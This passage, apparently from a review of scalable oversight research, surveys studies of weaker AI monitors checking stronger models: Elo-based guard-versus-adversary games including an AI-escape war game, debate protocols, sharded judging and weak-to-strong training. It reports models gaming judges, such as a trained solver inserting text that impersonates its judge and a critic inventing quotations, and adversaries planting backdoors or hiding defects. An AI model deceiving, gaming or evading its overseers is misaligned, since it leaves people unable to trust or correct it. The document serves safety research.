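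The scoring rules would then need a default for output that nobody can assess. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who see no capability gain give a zero and stop, so they could dismiss a dangerous jailbreak because they didn't understand what it had produced. They can raise the level later, but only if someone suspects a problem. Treating every such output as severe until someone shows otherwise would reduce that risk, but it would also mean treating impressive-looking nonsense as an emergency. If Anthropic is right about Amazon's report, the government cut off a model used by hundreds of millions of people over output that Claude Haiku 4.5 could have helped to produce.

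## Oversight games between weaker monitors and stronger models

If people can't judge a model's work themselves, they can ask another model to check it. They would naturally choose a model they already trust, which will often be older and weaker. To estimate how often a weaker checker would succeed, Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one model, the guard, tries to catch or contain another, the adversary. They then used the results to predict how guards would do against much stronger adversaries.

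### Two ratings for every model

The experiments used 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of ChatGPT from early 2025. With a few exceptions, each model played every game in both roles, and the researchers gave it a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that each will win. If the guard has a rating of G and the adversary has a rating of H, the guard wins with probability

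1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard with the same rating as its adversary has an even chance of winning. If the adversary is 400 points ahead, the guard wins about 9 per cent of games, and if the lead is 800 points, about 1 per cent. These chances depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They wanted to know how much better a model gets as a guard or an adversary as its general ability increases. Panfilov and colleagues asked a similar question about jailbreaks, using exam scores to measure ability.

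### How skill grows with general ability

Engels and colleagues expected the relationship between a model's ability and its skill at the game to have three parts. Very weak models can't play at all, so small differences in ability between them don't matter. Above some threshold, skill rises with ability. Eventually a model plays as well as the game allows and further ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

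If g is general ability, skill at the game is

s + m × [max(0, g − a) − max(0, g − b)]

Skill stays at s until ability reaches a, rises with slope m until ability reaches b, and then stays flat. The researchers call this a double ReLU because each of the two max terms is a ReLU, a function common in neural networks.

The first test was a simple counting game. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by taking one token and then leaving a multiple of five after every turn. The models had to write a short program to choose each move. All three parts of the curve appeared, and among the stronger models, ratings were higher for going first than for going second.

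The researchers included a flat part in the curves for the oversight games only where it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The slope m matters most for oversight. If it is larger for guards than for adversaries, the balance shifts towards the guard as both become more capable.

### Mafia, debate, code review and a war game

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers act as guards and one player is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates a villager each night, and the surviving players spend each day discussing whom to vote out. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia before it eliminates too many of them. Models became better at both roles as their general ability increased, but improved faster as villagers.

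Debate favoured the guard more clearly. The two debaters were adversaries, and the guard was the judge. More capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This held for all four sets of questions.

Code review showed the opposite trend. The adversary altered a working program so that it still passed a set of hidden tests but gave a wrong answer to one input. The guard had to decide whether someone had tampered with it. Guards had higher ratings than adversaries over the range tested, but adversaries' ratings rose faster as models became more capable. If both trends continued, a sufficiently capable model would be better at the adversary's role than at the guard's.

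The adversaries improved more through programming skill than through deception. Weaker models often failed to produce a working alteration, so the guard won by default. More capable models produced working alterations more often, but the guard was just as likely to notice them. This kind of improvement stops once a model produces a working alteration every time. Extrapolating the adversaries' trend to much stronger models may therefore exaggerate the danger, unless those models also learn to make alterations that are harder to spot.

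The war game is about a fictional company whose AI system wants to escape. The adversary plays the system and the guard plays its monitor. Each submits five actions for every simulated month, and a third model narrates what happens and decides who wins. Models with greater general ability performed better as guards. In an account of an earlier version of the study, Engels and colleagues reported that adversaries also improved with general ability, though more slowly. In the final version, adversaries' performance stays mostly flat as general ability increases.

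The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was less capable than the strongest player by the study's measure. If it couldn't distinguish a good escape plan from an excellent one, stronger adversaries would gain little from their extra ability. The flat line may therefore partly reflect the narrator's limits. The researchers also caution that planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

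### Chains of trusted models

A very weak guard has little chance against a very strong adversary, so several proposals for scalable oversight would work in stages. A trusted model vets one that is slightly more capable. If that succeeds, the newly trusted model vets a more capable one, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. If every step has to succeed and the steps are independent, the probability of overall success is

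P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the guard's probability of winning that step, from the Elo formula. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap between guard and adversary is smaller. It also adds another chance to fail.

The calculation is simplest if both slopes are 1, so that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first guard and the final adversary. Let A be the guard's built-in advantage, meaning the number of points by which a guard outrates an adversary of the same general ability. If the steps are of equal size, then

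P = (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))^(−n)

For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Number of steps | Even game (A = 0) | Game that favours the guard (A = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In the even game, splitting the gap in two raises the guard's chance of winning each step from 9 to 24 per cent. But the guard has to win both steps, which happens less than 6 per cent of the time, so a single step is better. In the game that favours the guard, it wins each of two steps 76 per cent of the time, and both 58 per cent of the time. With four steps, its chance of winning each one rises to 85 per cent, but this no longer makes up for the extra chances to fail.

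Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the game is even or heavily favours the adversary. As the guard's advantage becomes very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in points. This is about one step for every 174 points, or eight or nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

They also found that, counterintuitively, nested oversight gets easier as the gap in general ability grows, provided the difference between the first guard's rating in the game and the final adversary's stays fixed. Suppose the two have equal ratings in the game, so that a single step succeeds half the time. With a general gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time, but with a gap of 800, four steps succeed 88 per cent of the time. This is because a guard that can win half the time against an opponent 800 points more capable must be playing a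 game that heavily favours guards.

High reliability requires a game that heavily favours the guard. To succeed 99 per cent of the time across a gap of 400 points, the guard needs a built-in advantage of about 1,120 points, even with the best number of steps. With that advantage, it would beat an adversary of equal general ability about 630 times for every loss.

None of the four games came close to this. The researchers took the slopes and starting points they had measured, chose the best number of steps, and estimated the chance of success for a general gap of 400 points:

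| Game | Who gains more from added ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Code review | Adversary | 10.0% |
| War game | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a guard that plays at random almost never wins, so their lower figures are not directly comparable with Debate's. The figures for Mafia and the war game are low even though ability helps the guard more than the adversary, because the slopes describe only how the balance changes, and a guard can improve faster than its opponent and still be far behind.

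Estimated success falls as the gap grows. In the earlier version of the study, it was almost zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

A company would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues consider the case where any failure means permanent loss of control. If each attempt fails with probability f, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

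ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f)

attempts. That is about 6.6 attempts if one in ten fails, and 69 if one in a hundred does. For comparison, the researchers cite a US safety standard for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation. At that failure rate, a company could repeat the process nearly 7,000 times before the chance of keeping control fell to half.

### General ability as a measure of oversight skill

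The models' Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap tested was 274 points. To estimate success at a gap of 400, the researchers had to extend their lines beyond the tested models and assume that the lines stayed straight. By their own theory, every line must flatten eventually. The estimates are too pessimistic if the adversaries' lines flatten first, and too optimistic if the guards' lines do.

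The Arena score is also an imperfect measure of ability, as the researchers acknowledge. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), voters don't learn which models they are comparing until they have voted, so they can't reward a famous name. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that Arena scores follow models' overall skill fairly well, but that voters still favour fluency, brevity and apparent confidence over abilities that take careful checking to appreciate, such as factual precision. A guard needs precision more than it needs fluency or apparent confidence, so a model could gain many points on the Arena without becoming a better guard.

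Newer evidence supports a link between general ability and skill at games like Mafia. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 social games, including six in which some players have secret roles. The models' ranking in those six games was close to their ranking on MMLU-Pro, the exam that Panfilov and colleagues used, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). The smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents in most of these games, which fits the flat beginning of the three-part curve.

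However, the link depends on the game. In economic games, such as bargaining over how to divide tokens, the correlation was −0.05. The smallest model came last overall but first in three of the games. A developer therefore can't assume a model with a high general score will be good at a new kind of oversight.

He and colleagues also found that a model could be much better at one role than the other. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions while hidden spies try to get onto those teams. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating of any model against the spies, 1,296, but a middling 1,076 as a spy. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar rating as a spy, 1,050, but the lowest of any model against them, 603. Engels and colleagues fitted one line for all guards and one for all adversaries. Those lines can describe the average model well but be badly wrong about a particular pair.

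*The Oversight Gap* (2026) casts more doubt on general ability as a predictor of how well a model monitors. It tested nine language models as safety monitors. Even with all the information they needed to decide correctly every time, they fell an average of 39.1 percentage points short of a perfect score, with a range of 30 to 49 points. The shortfall had no detectable relationship with general capability (a rank correlation of 0.15), although a sample of nine models is too small to detect any but a very strong relationship.

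The task was simple enough for a 20-line program to get a perfect score, and the language models scored at least 99.7 per cent once they were told what to compare. They had struggled because they didn't know what to look for. A developer who knows which comparison would expose a failure can add it to the monitor's instructions, which may help more than switching to a more capable monitor. But an overseer who is less capable than the system may not know which comparison to add.

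### Guards that expect an attack

The guards in these games had an important advantage because they knew to expect trouble. Villagers in Mafia know that one of the players is against them, and both sides in the war game read in the opening text that the AI system is secretly planning to escape. A real monitor would see mostly honest work, and would have to notice the rare exception without raising so many false alarms that people stopped paying attention.

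However, the adversaries were only following prompts from Engels and colleagues to deceive or escape. The researchers left out one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it refused so often to play the war game. They would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially, but couldn't because many of the models were proprietary. A model with goals of its own might behave differently. Training could also make an adversary much more effective against a particular guard, as it did for the program that beat KataGo at Go.

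Detecting a problem is also only part of a monitor's job. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) staged negotiations between models over a used car. The seller knew the transmission was failing and had instructions to hide it. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment. Each combination of models negotiated 100 times.

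The warnings made buyers walk away more often. But less capable buyers often couldn't use a warning to negotiate a fair price, and some accepted a bad deal even after hearing that the seller was hiding something. Telling the seller about the monitor changed its behaviour but did not fully stop it from hiding information.

The monitor had about 2 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen seller had 235 billion. This suggests that a small model can give useful warnings about a much larger one, at least when it can read the larger model's reasoning. Coffey and colleagues checked a sample of the warnings by hand for false alarms, but that check couldn't show how often the monitor had missed a deception. Like the weaker buyers, human overseers could have difficulty deciding what to do when a monitor flags a problem in a million lines of code.

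### Stronger models since 2025

Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between February and April 2025, and models have since become far more capable. This matters most for code review, the game in which adversaries gained more than guards from added ability. The measured lines can't show whether adversaries have now overtaken guards of the same ability, because newer models are well beyond the tested range and either line may have flattened.

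METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has tested monitoring in a more realistic setting. In the prototype described in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents worked on a side task alongside their assigned task, and another model had to detect the side task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the relative strength of the agent and the monitor affected how accurately the monitor did this. That supports the basic idea of modelling oversight as a contest between two levels of ability, though it doesn't confirm the particular lines from 2025.

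### Guards that resemble their adversaries

In a chain of overseers at one company, each guard would probably vet a model closely related to itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. A guard may therefore overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one.

Similarity can also make a judge too generous. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, nine models judged answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, approved 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers but 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model answered 41 per cent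 correctly and the Llama model 51 per cent.

A company could use guards from a different developer, but it would then have to trust that developer's models. It might also have trouble finding a suitable guard for every step of the chain.

Similarity between one step and the next has a different effect and can make the whole chain more likely to succeed. The formula for nested oversight multiplies the steps' probabilities of success, which is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. In the earlier two-step example, each step succeeded 76 per cent of the time and both succeeded 58 per cent of the time. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76 per cent of the time, because one failure is enough to make the chain fail and a second does no further damage. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between steps could either reduce errors or compound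 them.

The formula also assumes that a guard has to win only one game to make the next model trustworthy. In practice, a guard would check many pieces of work, and what counts as winning would depend on the kind of misbehaviour. Suppose the adversary tries to sabotage 100 pieces of work and the guard catches each attempt independently with a probability of 99 per cent. If a single missed attempt is a disaster, the guard has to catch all 100, which it does only 37 per cent of the time. But if the developer would stop using the adversary after catching it once, even a guard that catches 10 per cent of attempts will almost certainly succeed, provided the first few misses do no lasting harm.

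## Debate and assisted judging by weaker judges

A judge who can't find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. Debate relies on this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and rewarding whichever system the judge declares the winner.

### A debate about a holiday

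In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. At this point the judge would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

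Each debater raises only the objection it thinks will win, so the debate follows a single line of argument and the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, she should have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali is a better choice than Alaska.

Debate saves the judge a great deal of work. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there would be a million possible debates, but the judge would read only six statements. The method works if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test, since it may be true of only some questions.

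### What a limited judge could decide in theory

To study which questions debate could help a judge answer, Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, they can handle NP, the questions whose answers are quick to check. With debate and perfect play, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

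Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for each half. If her overall total is wrong, either the halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong, and Bob names a wrong half. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again names a wrong part. After about 30 rounds they are arguing about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and one simple test.

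Bob wins this debate because he can count the primes himself, so he always knows which half is wrong. In a debate about a business plan or a scientific theory, he may have no reliable way to find the error.

### Arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Her opponent, Bob, may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but he has to show the judge the bad step, and a random guess has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Researchers named this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. It is a difficulty for debate because Alice can win with a false conclusion against an equally capable opponent.

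Later protocols try to help the debater who has the correct answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) designs debates in which this debater has the higher expected payoff even when it can do only limited computation and its opponent can do vastly more. The method requires writing the task as a computation that consults human judgement only occasionally, which is hard for many real tasks.

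In prover-estimator debate, from 2025, Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob now has to estimate the probability that each is true. If he gives each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37 per cent chance of holding. Alice must then show that a particular estimate is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the aim as reducing the risk from arguments that persuade a judge who can't easily evaluate them. The protocol's guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

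### Judges who had not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Software marked quotations that came from the text, so a debater could not simply invent evidence.

The comparison was with a set-up called consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. The adviser's answer was wrong half the time.

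| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions and using the one that a model playing the judge rated highest. This made the judge more accurate when there were two debaters, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. Persuasive skill apparently helped the truthful debater more than the untruthful one, as long as an opponent could reply.

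In these experiments, though, the judge's main disadvantage was not having the text, and a verified quotation provides part of it. A person overseeing a more capable system may have all the relevant text and still not understand it.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller on these tasks. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate also did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

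### When a critic helps

Forcing an adviser to defend a wrong answer half the time makes the adviser look worse than it would be in practice. Elasky and colleagues therefore let the stronger model choose its own answer to a programming or logic problem and argue for it. In the debate version, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge saw the problem, answer and arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct.

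They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the correct and the incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Stronger model and its judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
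|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes for the last two pairs are within the noise, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking made the difference, or to rule out that more capable pairs simply do better.

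Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer who only wants a verdict could save money by asking for one critique.

This is mixed news for overseeing very capable systems. A critic that is much better than the judge should become easier to find as models improve. But the judge must also be able to check the critic's objections, which gets harder as the work becomes more difficult. A judge can easily run a program on an input that supposedly breaks it, but an objection to the design of an experiment may take as much expertise to assess as the experiment itself.

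Carro and colleagues tested 507 human judges on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

With two answers to choose from, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The debate judges began well below that and ended not far above it. If their low starting score was partly bad luck, some of the improvement would have happened without a debate. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant.

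AI judges already knew many of the answers, and the effect of debate on them varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Some other evidence suggests that honesty is an advantage in these debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. But the study could not measure whether judges became more accurate, and a model that holds a false belief would presumably argue for it well.

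### Jailbreaking the judge

A model that wants a good verdict can in effect jailbreak its judge, by finding a form of words that gets bad work approved.

Manipulative rhetoric also sways human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, this moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Training against a judge would similarly select for effective rhetoric.

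Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. When the model had no opponent, it learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time. The model's reward went up while its accuracy went down, and the judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

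In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the weak judge and the correct answers, or about 45 per cent. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, a developer could not tell when accuracy started to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

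The critic did not become honest, though. In early trials its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long answers. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Instructions to confirm correct solutions ultimately made no difference, because the critic's reward depended on getting them rejected. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restrictions on the players, debate training will by default teach them to exploit the judge.

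### Splitting the judge's work

A judge may approve bad work because it has too much to check. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to grade an attempt to replicate a piece of AI research against 116 criteria. They measured its agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 when the judge graded everything at once and 0.79 when separate runs of the same model each graded some of the criteria. A single judge given the same total computing budget as those runs still scored 0.60.

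This splitting, which they call sharding, also let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. On the same material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with a split workload, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 when grading everything at once.

To attack the judge, a second model left the work unchanged but wrote eight versions of a report arguing that it met every criterion, then submitted the version that won the most approvals. On one replication attempt, the attack raised the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly accepted from 8 to 30 per cent. When the workload was split, the share was only 4 per cent under the same attack. An overloaded judge seems to leave some criteria unchecked and rely on the report for those, so the attacker only has to influence the judge's guesses about them.

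Splitting the work is less useful against an attacker who has a good argument for each criterion. When judges reviewed legal documents, a persuasive memo raised wrongful acceptances from 33 to 51 per cent, and splitting reduced them only to 40 per cent. Adding an opponent who argued that each criterion was unmet, a small-scale form of debate, reduced them to 16 per cent.

Akinwande and colleagues then gave the attacker five rounds in which to see which criteria the judge had rejected and rewrite the memo. With splitting alone, the attacker got 55 per cent of the failed criteria accepted at least once. With the opponent, that fell to 39 per cent, but the judge now wrongly rejected 24 to 31 per cent of the criteria that the work met. Jailbreak defences have the same weakness against an attacker who gets feedback and can keep trying.

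### Errors that several models share

An opponent can't object to an error it hasn't noticed. In these experiments, the solver and the critic usually run on the same model, and Elasky and colleagues found that critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers. When both debaters make the same mistake, the judge sees two capable models agreeing on it.

As with two judges, correlated errors limit what a larger panel can add. Suppose n judges vote and their errors have an average correlation of ρ. In reducing random error, they are worth about

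n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. If ρ is 0.25, the figure that Gorbett and colleagues measured between openly available models, seven judges are worth 2.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than four. Even that limit will fall if models' mistakes keep becoming more alike as they improve, the trend that Goel, Strüber and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025).

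Carro and colleagues' results from panels of judges are consistent with this. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even when more judges were added. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, those in the minority gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones. In more varied panels, they gave up incorrect answers more readily.

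### Checks that a false claim can't reliably pass

Some claims allow a check that works however persuasive the system is. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. A reviewer can choose a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, this check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, will expose the error at least half the time. Ten checks, each with a fresh r, let a false claim through with probability at most

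(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

or about one in a thousand. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build a general method of oversight on this idea. An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts its claim only if it passes enough checks. The checks don't have to be independent, as long as each has at most a one-half chance of passing a false claim whatever happened in the earlier rounds.

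People make mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues also include the reviewer's reliability. If a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the reviewer performs it correctly with probability at least c, the bound for each check becomes

1 − c(1 − q)

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, this is 0.55, so ten checks let through at most about one false claim in 400. Adding checks makes false approvals rarer, but it also makes false rejections more common, because any mistake might lead the reviewer to reject a true claim. If mistakes are independent, the reviewer performs all ten checks correctly only 35 per cent of the time.

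The checks also need a good chance of finding the problem. In the paper's running example, a model draws up a conference timetable and claims it has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement and checks some at random. If only one of 100 requirements fails, a random check picks it 1 per cent of the time. An organiser who is right 90 per cent of the time would need more than 300 successful checks to cut the risk of a false approval to 5 per cent.

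Unlike a timetable, most software has no complete list of requirements, so there is nothing to sample from and no value for q. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues give some idea of what happens without such a list. A weaker model questioned a stronger one freely, then accepted or rejected its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones.

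### Choosing a safe default when overseers are worried

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, take a different approach that can tolerate poor judges. An AI agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score each action, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

U − λΔ

Here U is the agent's own rating of the action, and Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the default. If λ is zero, the system chooses the action the agent rates highest, and if λ is large enough, it always chooses the default.

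The system adjusts λ as it learns how its choices turned out. If L is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and α is the rate of bad outcomes that the developer will accept, λ changes each time by

η(L − α)

where η sets the size of the steps. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 good outcomes to cancel one bad one. This keeps bad outcomes to about one in 20 in the long run. Overman and Bayati prove that it works even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the default is always safe and the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

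They tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the code. With a target of 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent of the chosen solutions contained a planted flaw, compared with 55 per cent without oversight.

The safety guarantee reduced performance considerably. The chosen solutions fixed 14.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 29.0 per cent without oversight and 12.0 per cent when the system always used the default. Meeting the guarantee is therefore weak evidence that the overseers are good, because a system with poor overseers can meet its target by using the default most of the time.

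The method also requires knowing whether each outcome was bad. The researchers knew because they had planted the flaws, but in scalable oversight a flaw may go unnoticed for years. Because λ rises only after something has gone wrong, Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

### What AI companies use

The companies' own papers on debate are consistent with the October 2026 finding by Bodkin and colleagues that there is no documented case of a leading developer using such protocols in production. Irving and colleagues were at OpenAI when they proposed the method, and some of Khan's co-authors were at Anthropic when they tested it on questions about stories. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, come closest to production because they trained a capable model on hard problems. They still call their work an early step, and say the most critical open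 question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers. Companies may also use methods they haven't published.

AI companies do use models to review other models' work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In his account of software development at the company, automatic reviews serve as a guardrail and people step in only by exception. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who says there is now little choice but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one produced. A second copy is convenient but especially likely to miss the same mistakes as the first. Neither account describes anyone arguing the other side.

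## Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate is meant to help a weak judge reach better verdicts. In weak-to-strong supervision, developers instead train a stronger model on the weak judge's labels, mistakes included, and rely on the model to become more accurate than the labels. This could work if the stronger model can already do the task, because the labels would then only need to indicate which task the developer wants done.

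### Performance gap recovered

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the stronger model, or student, with its weak supervisor and with a ceiling, which is the score of a second copy of the student that trained on the correct answers:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the student scores 70 per cent, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

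In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get a fifth of the answers wrong, as the ceiling model does. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling model's. If the supervisor scores 78 per cent and the ceiling model 80, a chance gain of one percentage point raises the student's PGR by 0.5.

### GPT-4 and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2

Burns and colleagues introduced the measure at OpenAI in 2023. Their strongest student was GPT-4, and their weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page. They tried three kinds of task.

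| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings |

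The confidence method rewards the student for matching the labels and also for making confident predictions, even ones that contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

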